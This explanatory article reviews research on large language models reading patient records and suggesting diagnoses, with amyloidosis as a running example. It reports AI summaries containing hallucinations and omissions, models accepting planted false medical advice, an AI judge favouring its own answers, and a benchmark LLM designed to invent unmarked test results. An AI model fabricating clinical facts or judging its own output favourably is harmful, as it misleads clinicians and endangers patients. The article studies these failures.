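### Why more text can make answers worse

LLMs tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long text. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) examines this "lost in the middle" problem in patient records. With the full record loaded, the score was 6.7% on requests that depended on the middle of the record. But the test had only 83 requests, and the best method scored 25.3% overall, so the result is a poor guide to how often a stronger system would fail.

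A long input can worsen a model's performance even when the model finds every relevant fact. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models did worse on longer inputs even after the researchers had removed all distracting material. Shortening the input restored some of the lost performance.

In *CliCARE* (2025), however, models generally did better on cancer records when they could take in 20,000 tokens instead of 2,000 or 8,000. The results may be compatible, because a model limited to 2,000 tokens could miss most of what matters, and 20,000 tokens is only a fifth of the median Wisconsin record. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply on longer records for some small models and much less for others. Patients with longer records also tend to have more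 complicated illnesses, so length may not explain all of the decline.

### What summaries get wrong

Estimates of how often AI summaries contain false statements vary widely, partly because researchers often use another LLM to check them. Shah and colleagues used an LLM to compare 719 ChatEHR summaries with the records. It found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it) per summary. Half of the summaries had at most one such error. People who reviewed errors from an earlier batch found that most involved the order of events, numbers such as test results, who had done what, or the overall purpose of a patient's care. One example was mistaking an investigation of the lungs for one of the heart, which could badly mislead a doctor trying to explain breathlessness.

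Bodanki, Capone and colleagues found a higher rate when they tested a tool from Epic, a large supplier of record systems, at seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers' automated detector flagged 11.79% of about 40,000 statements as hallucinations. In a validation test on only five summaries, the detector had agreed with physicians on 97% of statements. If it also disagreed with them on 3% of the full set, and every disagreement was a false alarm, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

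The Duke researchers checked 187 of Scout's statements by hand, covering five patients. The LLM judge had flagged 17 of them as unsupported, but the record supported 11 of those, and 2 more were correct but lacked a proper citation. The other 4 were errors, about 2% of the statements checked. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that automated checks can overstate the number of errors several times over.

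A more basic problem with the Epic tool was that it drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Because notes repeat each other, those it used may have held much more than 5.8% of the information, but the tool could easily miss an old letter that nobody had copied forward. It was also inconsistent. When the researchers generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

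Omissions seem to be more common than invented facts, and they are harder to spot. *OmitEHR* (2026) tests software that looks for facts missing from AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 summaries. They agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries, and on an average of 2.84 per summary. The average was 5.64 when counting every omission that at least one of them considered meaningful, so even clinicians often disagree about what a summary should include. Galen Growth, a market research firm, cites a Mayo Clinic test of five summary tools in which the mean error rate was about 26% and roughly three quarters of the errors were omissions.

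Older models often omitted relevant information and made things up. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits omitted something clinically relevant and 42% contained hallucinations. Most errors had little potential for harm. The omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint, which a later doctor needs in order to reconsider a diagnosis.

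Doctors' summaries are imperfect too. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared AI and human summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* reports that they rated the two equally good overall. The LLM's summaries contained more omissions and inaccuracies, but unsupported statements were just as common in the doctors' summaries. Some of the doctors' unsupported statements may have been facts they knew but had never put in the notes.

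AI may summarise a limited set of documents better than doctors do. Northwestern's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports* describes one such result for reports that can run to dozens of pages. Longer histories and rare diseases are harder. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians compared 104 summaries with the records and judged 97 of them accurate, but found the summaries weaker at capturing rare diseases and the order of events over long periods. Amyloidosis presents both difficulties because it is rare and its signs can appear years apart.

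### Whether clinicians find more or work faster

The best evidence that these tools help comes from the Scout trial. Gao and colleagues gave 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties ten cases each, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system alone. The tasks were realistic, such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Physicians who knew the patients then scored the work without knowing which method had produced it.

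Tasks took an average of 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it, a reduction of 37.6%. Completeness was 0.84 points higher on a 10-point scale with Scout, and accuracy was about the same. But participants thought they had done slightly worse with Scout, perhaps because they hadn't found the information themselves. None of the seven specialties was primary care, and 6 minutes is still a third of an 18-minute visit.

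Automatic summaries have helped doctors less in everyday clinics. Chin, Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned 284 outpatient clinicians at UCLA to use Epic's chart summaries or work as usual for 90 days in early 2026. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that the tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Clinicians used 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries it produced, and the share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. More than half reported concerns about inaccuracy or other limitations.

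Yet the clinicians with summaries reported a workload 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale, and slightly less burnout. The trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, lists workload as the main outcome. This effect is odd, since most clinicians ignored the tool most of the time. They knew whether they had the tool, so expectations may explain part of the effect. The summaries may also have helped with a few difficult patients, which an average time saving would not show.

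Summaries seem to be more popular on hospital wards than in clinics. In *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*, notes from a conference talk about Hartford, Connecticut's hospital system, Lin (2026) records that use dropped quickly in clinics while ward teams were very happy with the tool. Ward doctors have to write a long account of each patient's stay, so a draft saves them work. A GP with ten minutes may never have planned to read the old notes, in which case a summary adds to the reading.

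Clinicians may find it more useful to ask their own questions. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a search-based assistant at a Belgian university hospital that 1,028 people used over five months, with more than half of the clinicians using it at least weekly. At Stanford, 1,075 of the roughly 7,000 people with access to ChatEHR used it routinely, opening about 23,000 sessions in its first three months.

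### Errors copied from note to note

If a doctor wrongly records that the breathless man has asthma, later doctors may copy the diagnosis into their own notes. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that such errors can spread until there are too many copies to correct. An LLM that reads the record may then find asthma in twenty notes and a normal breathing test in one. The repetition looks like agreement between twenty doctors, although only one of them made the diagnosis.

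LLMs also tend to accept text that sounds medical. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York put false statements into realistic discharge notes, including advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted this advice. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) reports that the study covered 20 models, which were easier to mislead with discharge notes than with social media conversations.

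But some models are very good at finding errors when asked to look for them. Targeted Oncology (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors that researchers had planted in complex cancer discharge summaries. Cancer specialists found 47.8%, and a smaller model that can run on a hospital's own computers found 35.6%. A clinician might therefore learn more by asking an LLM to look for contradictions than by asking it for a summary. Looking for contradictions would help with the asthma diagnosis only if the record includes the normal breathing test.

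### Records held somewhere else

In the Wisconsin study, patients whose primary care doctor belonged to the same health system had a median of 55,642 words of notes, compared with 6,724 for patients with an outside doctor or none. Some in the second group may have been healthier, but many probably had notes in another system. At 6% of visits in 2022 and early 2023, there were no earlier notes.

Access to outside records can change a diagnosis. At Stanford, pathologists had applied almost 70 stains to a lymph node biopsy without identifying the type of cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another institution in the shared records, which prompted a review by skin pathologists and led to a definite diagnosis. More than half of ChatEHR sessions include outside records. Users soon asked for scanned documents, which ChatEHR did not yet include.

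The surgeon who operated on the breathless man's wrists may work at a hospital that doesn't share its records with the GP's practice. If so, neither the GP nor the LLM can find the operations, even by reading every record available to them. Nor can they find anything that nobody wrote down. A summary that lists "no previous surgery" would then be misleading, because the software can only establish that the records it received don't mention any.

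## Listing possible diagnoses across specialties

If the surgeon's and neurologist's letters do reach the breathless man's GP, the GP can give an LLM the whole record and ask what could be wrong. The LLM isn't short of time or trained in only one specialty, so it may be more likely than the GP to connect the wrist operations, the numb feet and the signs of heart failure, and to list amyloidosis as a possible diagnosis.

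### Three findings and one disease

The type of amyloidosis that would best fit this man involves transthyretin, a protein that the liver releases into the blood. In this disease, the protein loses its shape and builds up in tissue. In the wrist it can press on a nerve and cause carpal tunnel syndrome, which a hand surgeon treats. In the heart it stiffens the muscle and causes heart failure, which a cardiologist treats. In the nerves of the feet it causes numbness, so the patient sees a neurologist. Some patients inherit a faulty gene for the protein. In the more common "wild-type" form, the gene is normal and the disease appears in old age, mostly in men.

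Each of these signs usually has a more common cause. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients like this man has the disease, and that the three signs have likelihood ratios of 5, 4 and 6 (these figures are invented).

| Findings considered | Odds of amyloidosis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Carpal tunnel syndrome in both wrists (× 5) | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| Heart failure (× 4) | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |
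| Numb feet (× 6) | 6 to 999 | 0.6% |
| All three (× 120) | 120 to 999 | 10.7% |

A specialist who knows about only one of the findings would correctly consider amyloidosis very unlikely. Together, the findings raise its probability to about 11%, which is high enough to make testing reasonable.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it, which may not be true. Diabetes makes carpal tunnel syndrome, heart failure and numb feet all more likely, so a diabetic patient could easily have all three without amyloidosis. If numb feet had a ratio of only 2 once the other two findings were known, the combined ratio would be 40 and the probability just under 4%. But diabetes doesn't rule out amyloidosis. In *Treatment characteristics of patients with hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis*, 23% of 119 patients with symptoms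 also had diabetes.

The same 119 patients waited a median of 3 years from their first symptoms to a diagnosis, and a quarter waited 8 years or more. The most common first symptoms were carpal tunnel syndrome (37%), heart failure (30%) and nerve damage in the limbs (17%), so patients with the same disease probably first saw different specialists.

When transthyretin amyloidosis affects the heart, diagnosis is typically delayed by about six years, according to the *World Heart Federation Consensus on Transthyretin Amyloidosis Cardiomyopathy (ATTR-CM)* (2023). The consensus attributes the delay to overlap with other conditions, low awareness, a belief that the disease is rare, and the past need for a biopsy. Delays were longer in patients with a history of carpal tunnel syndrome, even though it is an early clue. One reason may be that their delay is counted from an earlier date.

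The measured delay in diagnosis depends heavily on which symptom it is counted from. *Wild-type transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis*, a survey of 118 Czech patients, found that doctors took an average of 14 months to suspect the disease after the problem that eventually raised suspicion, usually heart failure, had appeared, and another 2.5 months to confirm it. But 54% of the patients had a history of carpal tunnel syndrome, which had begun a median of 99 months earlier.

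Delays have shortened in some places without LLMs. *Small Hearts, Big Clues*, a 2026 review, describes one centre where the median time to diagnosis for women with heart symptoms fell from 750 days in 2018–2021 to 86 days in 2021–2024. The review attributes the fall mainly to greater awareness and screening protocols. A simple rule to consider amyloidosis in anyone with heart failure and past carpal tunnel surgery might catch the breathless man. But such a rule helps with only one disease, and a GP can't remember one for each of several thousand rare diseases.

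### From disease tables to language models

Computer scientists and doctors have worked on this problem since the 1950s. In 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued in *Science* that difficult cases were the right test for diagnostic computers. In 1972, Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds published a program that used the odds calculation above, known as Bayes' rule, to distinguish between causes of acute abdominal pain. INTERNIST-1, which Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers described in 1982, covered several hundred diseases across internal medicine.

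INTERNIST-1 used a table of findings for each disease. Each finding had one number for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. The program added points for findings that fitted and subtracted points for expected findings that were missing. A doctor could look up why a disease had come first, and the program could not list a made-up disease. But experts had to write and update every table, and the user had to enter each finding in the program's own vocabulary, which few doctors could do in a short appointment.

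An LLM splits the text into tokens and calculates how likely each possible next token is, given everything before it. It adds one of the likely tokens, then repeats the process. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the result as a statistical approximation of a differential diagnosis. If a record mentions wrist surgery, a stiff heart and numb feet, and ends with a request for possible causes, "amyloidosis" becomes a likely continuation because case reports and textbooks in the training data often mention it alongside these findings. Nobody has to build a table or write a rule connecting them, and the GP can paste in the surgeon's letter unedited.

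The drawback is that an LLM doesn't explicitly calculate the order of the list from base rates. Doctors publish case reports about unusual patients, so a rare disease may appear much more often in medical writing than in practice. An LLM trained on this writing could rank rare diseases too high, though later training and the wording of the request can also affect the ranking.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an LLM estimates the probability of a disease before and after a test result. (Brodeur also led the Boston test of AMIE, which is a separate study.) It used five primary care cases that 553 clinicians had already answered. OpenAI's o1-preview did about as well as the older GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's. On a case about reduced blood flow to the heart, o1-preview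 was considerably more accurate than both GPT-4 and the clinicians at estimating the probability after a test. Five cases are too few to show that LLMs handle base rates well in general, but doctors don't seem to handle them especially well.

Diagnostic programs built on disease tables are still useful. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared one such program with two LLMs. The program listed the correct diagnosis more often and ranked it higher, although the LLMs also did well.

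### Hard cases and emergency patients

The study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026, mainly tested whether an LLM could name the right disease. The probability cases were a small part of it.

One study tested o1-preview on 143 New England Journal of Medicine case conferences from 2021 to 2024. Two physicians scored each of its lists from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and came first in 52%. Including suggestions that were very close or only potentially helpful raises the first figure to 97.9%. In 70 cases previously used to test GPT-4, o1-preview listed the exact or a very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. It also did better than physicians on a subset of 101 cases.

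The model may have seen some of these cases before, since its training data ran to October 2023. It was 79.8% accurate on cases published before that date and 73.5% accurate on later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those percentages imply only 34 later cases, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect of memorisation. Another test used six cases that researchers have kept unpublished since the 1990s to prevent this problem. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources in an earlier study, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

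NEJM case conferences also share the weakness of other vignettes, that someone has already gathered the findings, and their patients have unusual diseases.

The second main test therefore used ordinary records from 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), explains how it worked. The researchers randomly selected patients whom the hospital had admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care over two weeks. They took text from the record at three moments:

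1. At triage, it contained the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and the nurse's note and provisional diagnosis.
2. After the emergency doctor's assessment, it also contained that doctor's history, examination and reasoning, along with blood tests and scan reports.
3. At admission, it added the ward or intensive care team's notes.

OpenAI's o1, the full version of o1-preview, and two senior internal medicine doctors each listed up to five diagnoses from the text available at each moment. Two other doctors read the whole record, agreed on a final diagnosis, and scored the lists without knowing whether a doctor or o1 had written them. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

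| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right or very close for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two doctors. Its advantage was statistically significant at triage and after the emergency assessment, but not at admission. Against the average of the two doctors, the gap was about 14 percentage points at triage, 15 after the emergency assessment and 7 at admission. Brodeur and colleagues emphasise that the gap was widest at triage, where the least information was available, but this is true only for the first doctor. The pattern is still encouraging for short appointments, because the model did relatively well before the hospital had completed its investigations.

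The comparison included only two doctors, so the result depends heavily on who they were. At admission, their scores differed by 9 points, and the better doctor was less than 3 points behind the model. Neither was an emergency specialist, and both worked from text about patients they could not see or question. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital, so serious disease was much more common among them than among people who visit a GP. From the second moment on, the text included another doctor's reasoning, which may have contained the answer.

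The study found less evidence that o1-preview was better at listing diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. In a set of teaching cases, its initial list included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly higher than the share listed by GPT-4, senior doctors or trainees.

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December, so both were well over a year old when the study came out. Its results are better read as a minimum for what current models can do with a written case.

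### Why 21 models seemed to fail

Two weeks before the *Science* study, Mass General Brigham researchers published results that seemed to conflict with it. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 LLMs on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. According to Mass General Brigham, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. But on questions about the differential diagnosis, failure rates often exceeded 80%.

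The main reason for the conflict is scoring.

| | Brodeur and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a list of possible diagnoses | Choose all the correct diagnoses from a set of options |
| Counts as a success | The list includes the final diagnosis or one very close to it | The answer includes every correct option and no incorrect one |
| Effect of one extra wrong diagnosis | None | The whole answer fails |

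Suppose the options for the breathless man include heart failure, lung disease, anaemia and a blood clot in the lung, and the first three are correct in the answer key. A model that chooses heart failure, lung disease and the clot fails because it missed anaemia and wrongly included the clot. The same list would count as a success in the *Science* study if the man turned out to have heart failure.

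Under all-or-nothing scoring, a moderate number of small mistakes causes a very high failure rate, much higher than on questions with one right answer. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, it will get all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8^8, assuming the mistakes are independent) and fail the other 83%.

Rao and colleagues also report the average proportion of correct answers, which, unlike the failure rate, gives credit for partly right answers. Across all question types, this average ranged from 81% to 90% depending on the model. In their statistical model, differential questions scored about 21 percentage points lower than final diagnosis questions. This weakness is far smaller than it appears from the failure rates.

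Timing also matters, because the differential questions came early in each vignette, while the final diagnosis questions came after the examination and test results. Doctors also find the later question easier, as the results for the emergency patients showed.

A score that counted dangerous omissions and unnecessary suggestions separately would be more useful to a GP than either scoring method. The *Science* study's method gives a list credit for including the right disease but ignores how many wrong suggestions come with it, each of which could lead to a false alarm. The all-or-nothing method penalises wrong suggestions, but it treats omitting a heart attack the same as adding a harmless extra possibility.

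Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on single answers too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them. Their results can't establish this contrast because no clinicians took the test, and doctors also commonly settle on a diagnosis too early. The researchers left the models' optional reasoning settings off, so a GP using the same models with those settings on might get better lists. Models designed for reasoning averaged 0.76 on a combined score for all stages of the case, compared with 0.67 for the others. But the vignettes are public, and models trained on them may have scored higher than they would on new patients.

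### Newer models in primary care cases

Comparisons with more recent models resemble ordinary appointments more closely but are less independent. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Doctorina, a product that combines several LLM components to interview and advise patients. The study compared Doctorina with eight doctors and four general models on 150 invented primary care cases in Polish. Each doctor or model had to question a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis. Several of the researchers work for a company called A.I. Doctor Medical Assist.

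| | Correct diagnosis listed first | Looser measure of a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% |

The looser measure also accepted a diagnosis from the reference list of alternatives. The doctors scored higher than two of the four general models on that measure, so the ranking depends on the scoring even with 2026 models. The general models were reviewed separately, which makes their comparison with the doctors less reliable than the comparison between Doctorina and the doctors.

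All five AI systems put the wrong diagnosis first in eight cases. In seven of those, every doctor who saw the case was also wrong. A second opinion from AI would not have helped much there, and some of these cases may have had debatable answers.

Nkansah and colleagues also cite a review of 83 studies, which found no detectable difference between generative AI and doctors overall but found that AI performed worse than expert doctors. The reviewers rated 76% of the studies as being at high risk of bias. Many of the studies must have tested models older than those in the table, so the average is weak evidence about current models, but it is a reason to be careful with any single favourable result.

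### General models and specialised clinical tools

A doctor who wants a second opinion can ask a general model or use a product built for clinicians. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on a dispute over which is better. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better in all three parts of the study. Two parts used 500 questions from standard medical tests, and AI models judged the answers. The third used 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and three physicians judged each answer without knowing its source.

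OpenEvidence called for a retraction, arguing that the general models could have seen the test questions in training. It also said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and had not disclosed this conflict of interest. Oermann stood by the results and the disclosures. The training data objection doesn't obviously apply to the 100 physician questions, which two outside experts interviewed by Spichak considered the most convincing part of the study.

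In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare pairs of AI answers to 620 real questions, matched to each physician's specialty. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about -2, and GPT-5.5 scored -21.

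The study's questions came from OpenEvidence users, and OpenEvidence sent out the surveys and, according to Spichak, paid the physicians. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller among those who didn't. It also won by a smaller margin on questions from HealthBench, an independent set. Answer length may also have affected the ratings, since physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

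Feng and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on AI judges, which the NYU study used in two of its three parts. When the researchers gave AI judges the same comparisons as the physicians, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the AI judges' rankings often differed from the physicians'. But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

This dispute matters less for the breathless man than it seems, because neither study mainly tested whether a tool could list possible diagnoses from a patient's findings. The largest group of Feng and colleagues' questions was about treatments and their side effects. Adam Rodman, a senior author on the *Science* study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. This division seems sensible, though it is one doctor's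 habit rather than a tested policy.

Extra medical training doesn't guarantee better answers from LLMs either. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (2026), most medical LLMs did no better than several general ones. The general models were often newer and larger, so the comparison can't show that medical training is useless.

### Systems for rare diseases

Some developers have built systems specifically for diseases that most doctors will never see. A prominent example is DeepRare, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which presents a different rare-disease system, DeepRare accepts a written description, a list of standardised symptom terms or genetic data, and returns a ranked list drawn from 3,134 diseases, with references. Ten specialists checked a sample of 180 cases and gave the references an average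 accuracy score of 95.4%. This score measures whether the references were sound, not how often DeepRare named the right disease.

Other systems imitate different ways doctors handle a puzzling patient. *RareAgents* (2024) simulates a team of specialists, with several LLM agents contributing to one diagnosis, because rare diseases often affect several organs. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) introduces Deep-DxSearch, which looks up similar past cases before it answers. Its developers trained it by rewarding successful searches and diagnoses. They report large gains over GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on rare diseases, and found that simpler training on worked examples often made a model worse on unfamiliar groups of patients. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes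 ongoing work with the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients whose illnesses other doctors could not explain.

These systems could help in a specialist clinic, where a rare disease is already a serious possibility. They are harder to use in general practice, because a GP has to suspect a rare disease before opening the tool. The breathless man's GP suspects heart failure and has no obvious reason to open it. Running the tool on every patient would remove the need for that suspicion, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, most of its suggestions would be wrong.

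### Whether the advantage grows across specialties

The amyloidosis example suggests that AI should help most when the findings belong to different specialties, but direct tests of this are harder to find. Neither the *Science* study nor the 21-model study separates cases within one specialty from cases that cross several.

Nkansah and colleagues come closest, with results for three levels of complexity. Doctorina put the correct diagnosis first in 83.5% of the simplest cases and 80.0% of the most complex ones. The doctors' figure fell from 63.9% to 36.7%, so the gap more than doubled, from about 20 points to 43. But only 15 cases were at the highest level, and the data were also compatible with a similar gap at every level. Complex cases also don't always cross specialties, since a complicated heart condition may involve only a cardiologist.

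LLMs have made the connection in individual cases. One NEJM case conference described a patient with Langerhans-cell histiocytosis, a rare disease of certain immune cells, in both the lungs and the liver. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* reports that o1-preview listed this diagnosis first, while GPT-4 listed nothing close to it. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the newer model's improvement, so it doesn't show how often LLMs make such connections.

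Earlier LLMs sometimes focused on one part of the body, as a specialist might. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* tested Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4 on 104 complex cases and sorted their suggestions by the chapters of an international disease classification, which mostly correspond to body systems. On average, 2.4 to 2.7 suggestions per case shared a chapter with each other, but only 1.2 to 1.4 shared a chapter with the final diagnosis. Those models are now far out of date, and the pattern may have disappeared along with many of their other errors. Still, the results show that training a model on textbooks from every specialty doesn't guarantee that it will consider diseases from all of them.

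A fair test would give doctors and LLMs the same patients twice, first with one specialty's notes and then with all of them, and measure how much each group improved. It would also need to include patients whose three findings each have a separate, common cause. A system that suggests amyloidosis for every patient with heart failure and numb feet would suggest the right diagnosis for the breathless man, but it would be of little use to his GP because it would also suggest amyloidosis for many patients who don't have it.

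## Choosing the next question or test

Even with a list of possible diagnoses, the breathless man's GP must decide whether to ask another question, examine him, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. The best choice changes with each answer. Researchers call this step-by-step process sequential diagnosis, and most evaluations of LLMs on written cases leave it out.

### What a question is worth

One way to compare possible next steps is to work out how often the GP would name the right disease after each. Suppose the man has a 40% chance of heart failure, a 40% chance of lung disease and a 20% chance of anaemia (all figures in this example are invented). A GP who had to choose now would be right 40% of the time.

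Now suppose that 60% of patients with heart failure wake at night gasping, compared with 20% of those with lung disease and 10% of those with anaemia. If the man says yes, heart failure is the best choice. If he says no, lung disease is. The chance of being right is then the chance that he has heart failure and says yes, plus the chance that he has lung disease and says no:

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56.

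The same calculation works for other steps. In the table, half of the patients with anaemia have black stools, compared with 2% of the others. A blood test for strain on the heart is positive in 95% of patients with heart failure and 15% of the others.

| Next step | Chance of naming the right disease afterwards | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Nothing |
| Ask about black stools | 49% | A few seconds |
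| Ask about waking at night | 56% | A few seconds |
| Blood test for heart strain | 72% | A sample and a wait for the result |

The blood test is the most informative step, but the result may not arrive until the next day, whereas the GP can ask both questions immediately. The question about stools improves accuracy least, but a careful GP would still ask it because internal bleeding is dangerous to miss. A good choice therefore depends on time, cost and possible harm, as well as on how informative the question or test is.

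*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1968 program for kidney disease as an early system for sequential diagnosis. Such programs, like INTERNIST-1, depended on figures experts had to supply. An LLM can propose the next question without those figures, but researchers have to test whether it chooses well.

### How Microsoft tests sequential diagnosis

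Nori and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a benchmark called SDBench from 304 NEJM case conferences published between 2017 and 2025. Each case begins with two or three sentences. One says only that a 52-year-old man in Argentina had a fever and failing lungs, with cloudy patches on his scans and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The doctor or AI system working on the case then has three possible actions:

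- Ask about the patient's history or the findings of a physical examination.
- Order a test by name. "Blood work" is too vague, but a specific blood count is acceptable.
- Give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

An LLM called the Gatekeeper answers the requests. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results.

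Doctors and AI systems often asked for information that the published case didn't mention. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the information was not available, but this hinted that the request wouldn't lead to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had it invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as possible problems, but concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. They couldn't check the invented results against the real patient, since a test that wasn't done has no real result.

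Another LLM, the Judge, rates the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-level scale. The examples in the table are invented, for a case where the correct diagnosis is wild-type transthyretin amyloidosis of the heart.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a more specific version of it | Wild-type transthyretin amyloidosis causing heart failure |
| 4 | The right disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong | Transthyretin amyloidosis of the heart, type not stated |
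| 3 | The right general category with a major error | Amyloidosis of the heart caused by a different protein |
| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance | Heart muscle thickened by high blood pressure |
| 1 | Completely wrong | Asthma |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's care would stay largely the same. To check the Judge, physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from the AI system and half from doctors. They disagreed with the Judge about whether an answer was correct in only five cases, and in four of those they thought its grade was too strict. This agreement is reassuring, given that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers when Feng and colleagues used it as a judge.

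SDBench also estimates the cost of reaching each diagnosis. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions, but it ends when the doctor or AI system orders a test. Asking more questions after that requires another $300 visit. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large US health system. An LLM matches each requested test to a billing code and estimates a price for the few without a match.

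### A panel of simulated doctors

The system that Microsoft tests on these cases is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. An orchestrator is software that organises how an LLM works through a problem. In this one, a single LLM plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests at a time that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
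- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and for tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper alternatives and opposes expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The simulated doctors debate and then agree on one of the three actions. They give a diagnosis only when their certainty passes a threshold. In some versions, the system keeps a running total of costs, and the panel can cancel a test after seeing its price.

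Dr. Challenger's role is to prevent premature closure, and Nori and colleagues describe a case where the panel's approach worked. A man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated after drinking hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model's first round covered poisons available in the hospital, and a question about hand sanitiser led the patient to admit drinking it. A blood test supported the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often one good question replaces a scan.

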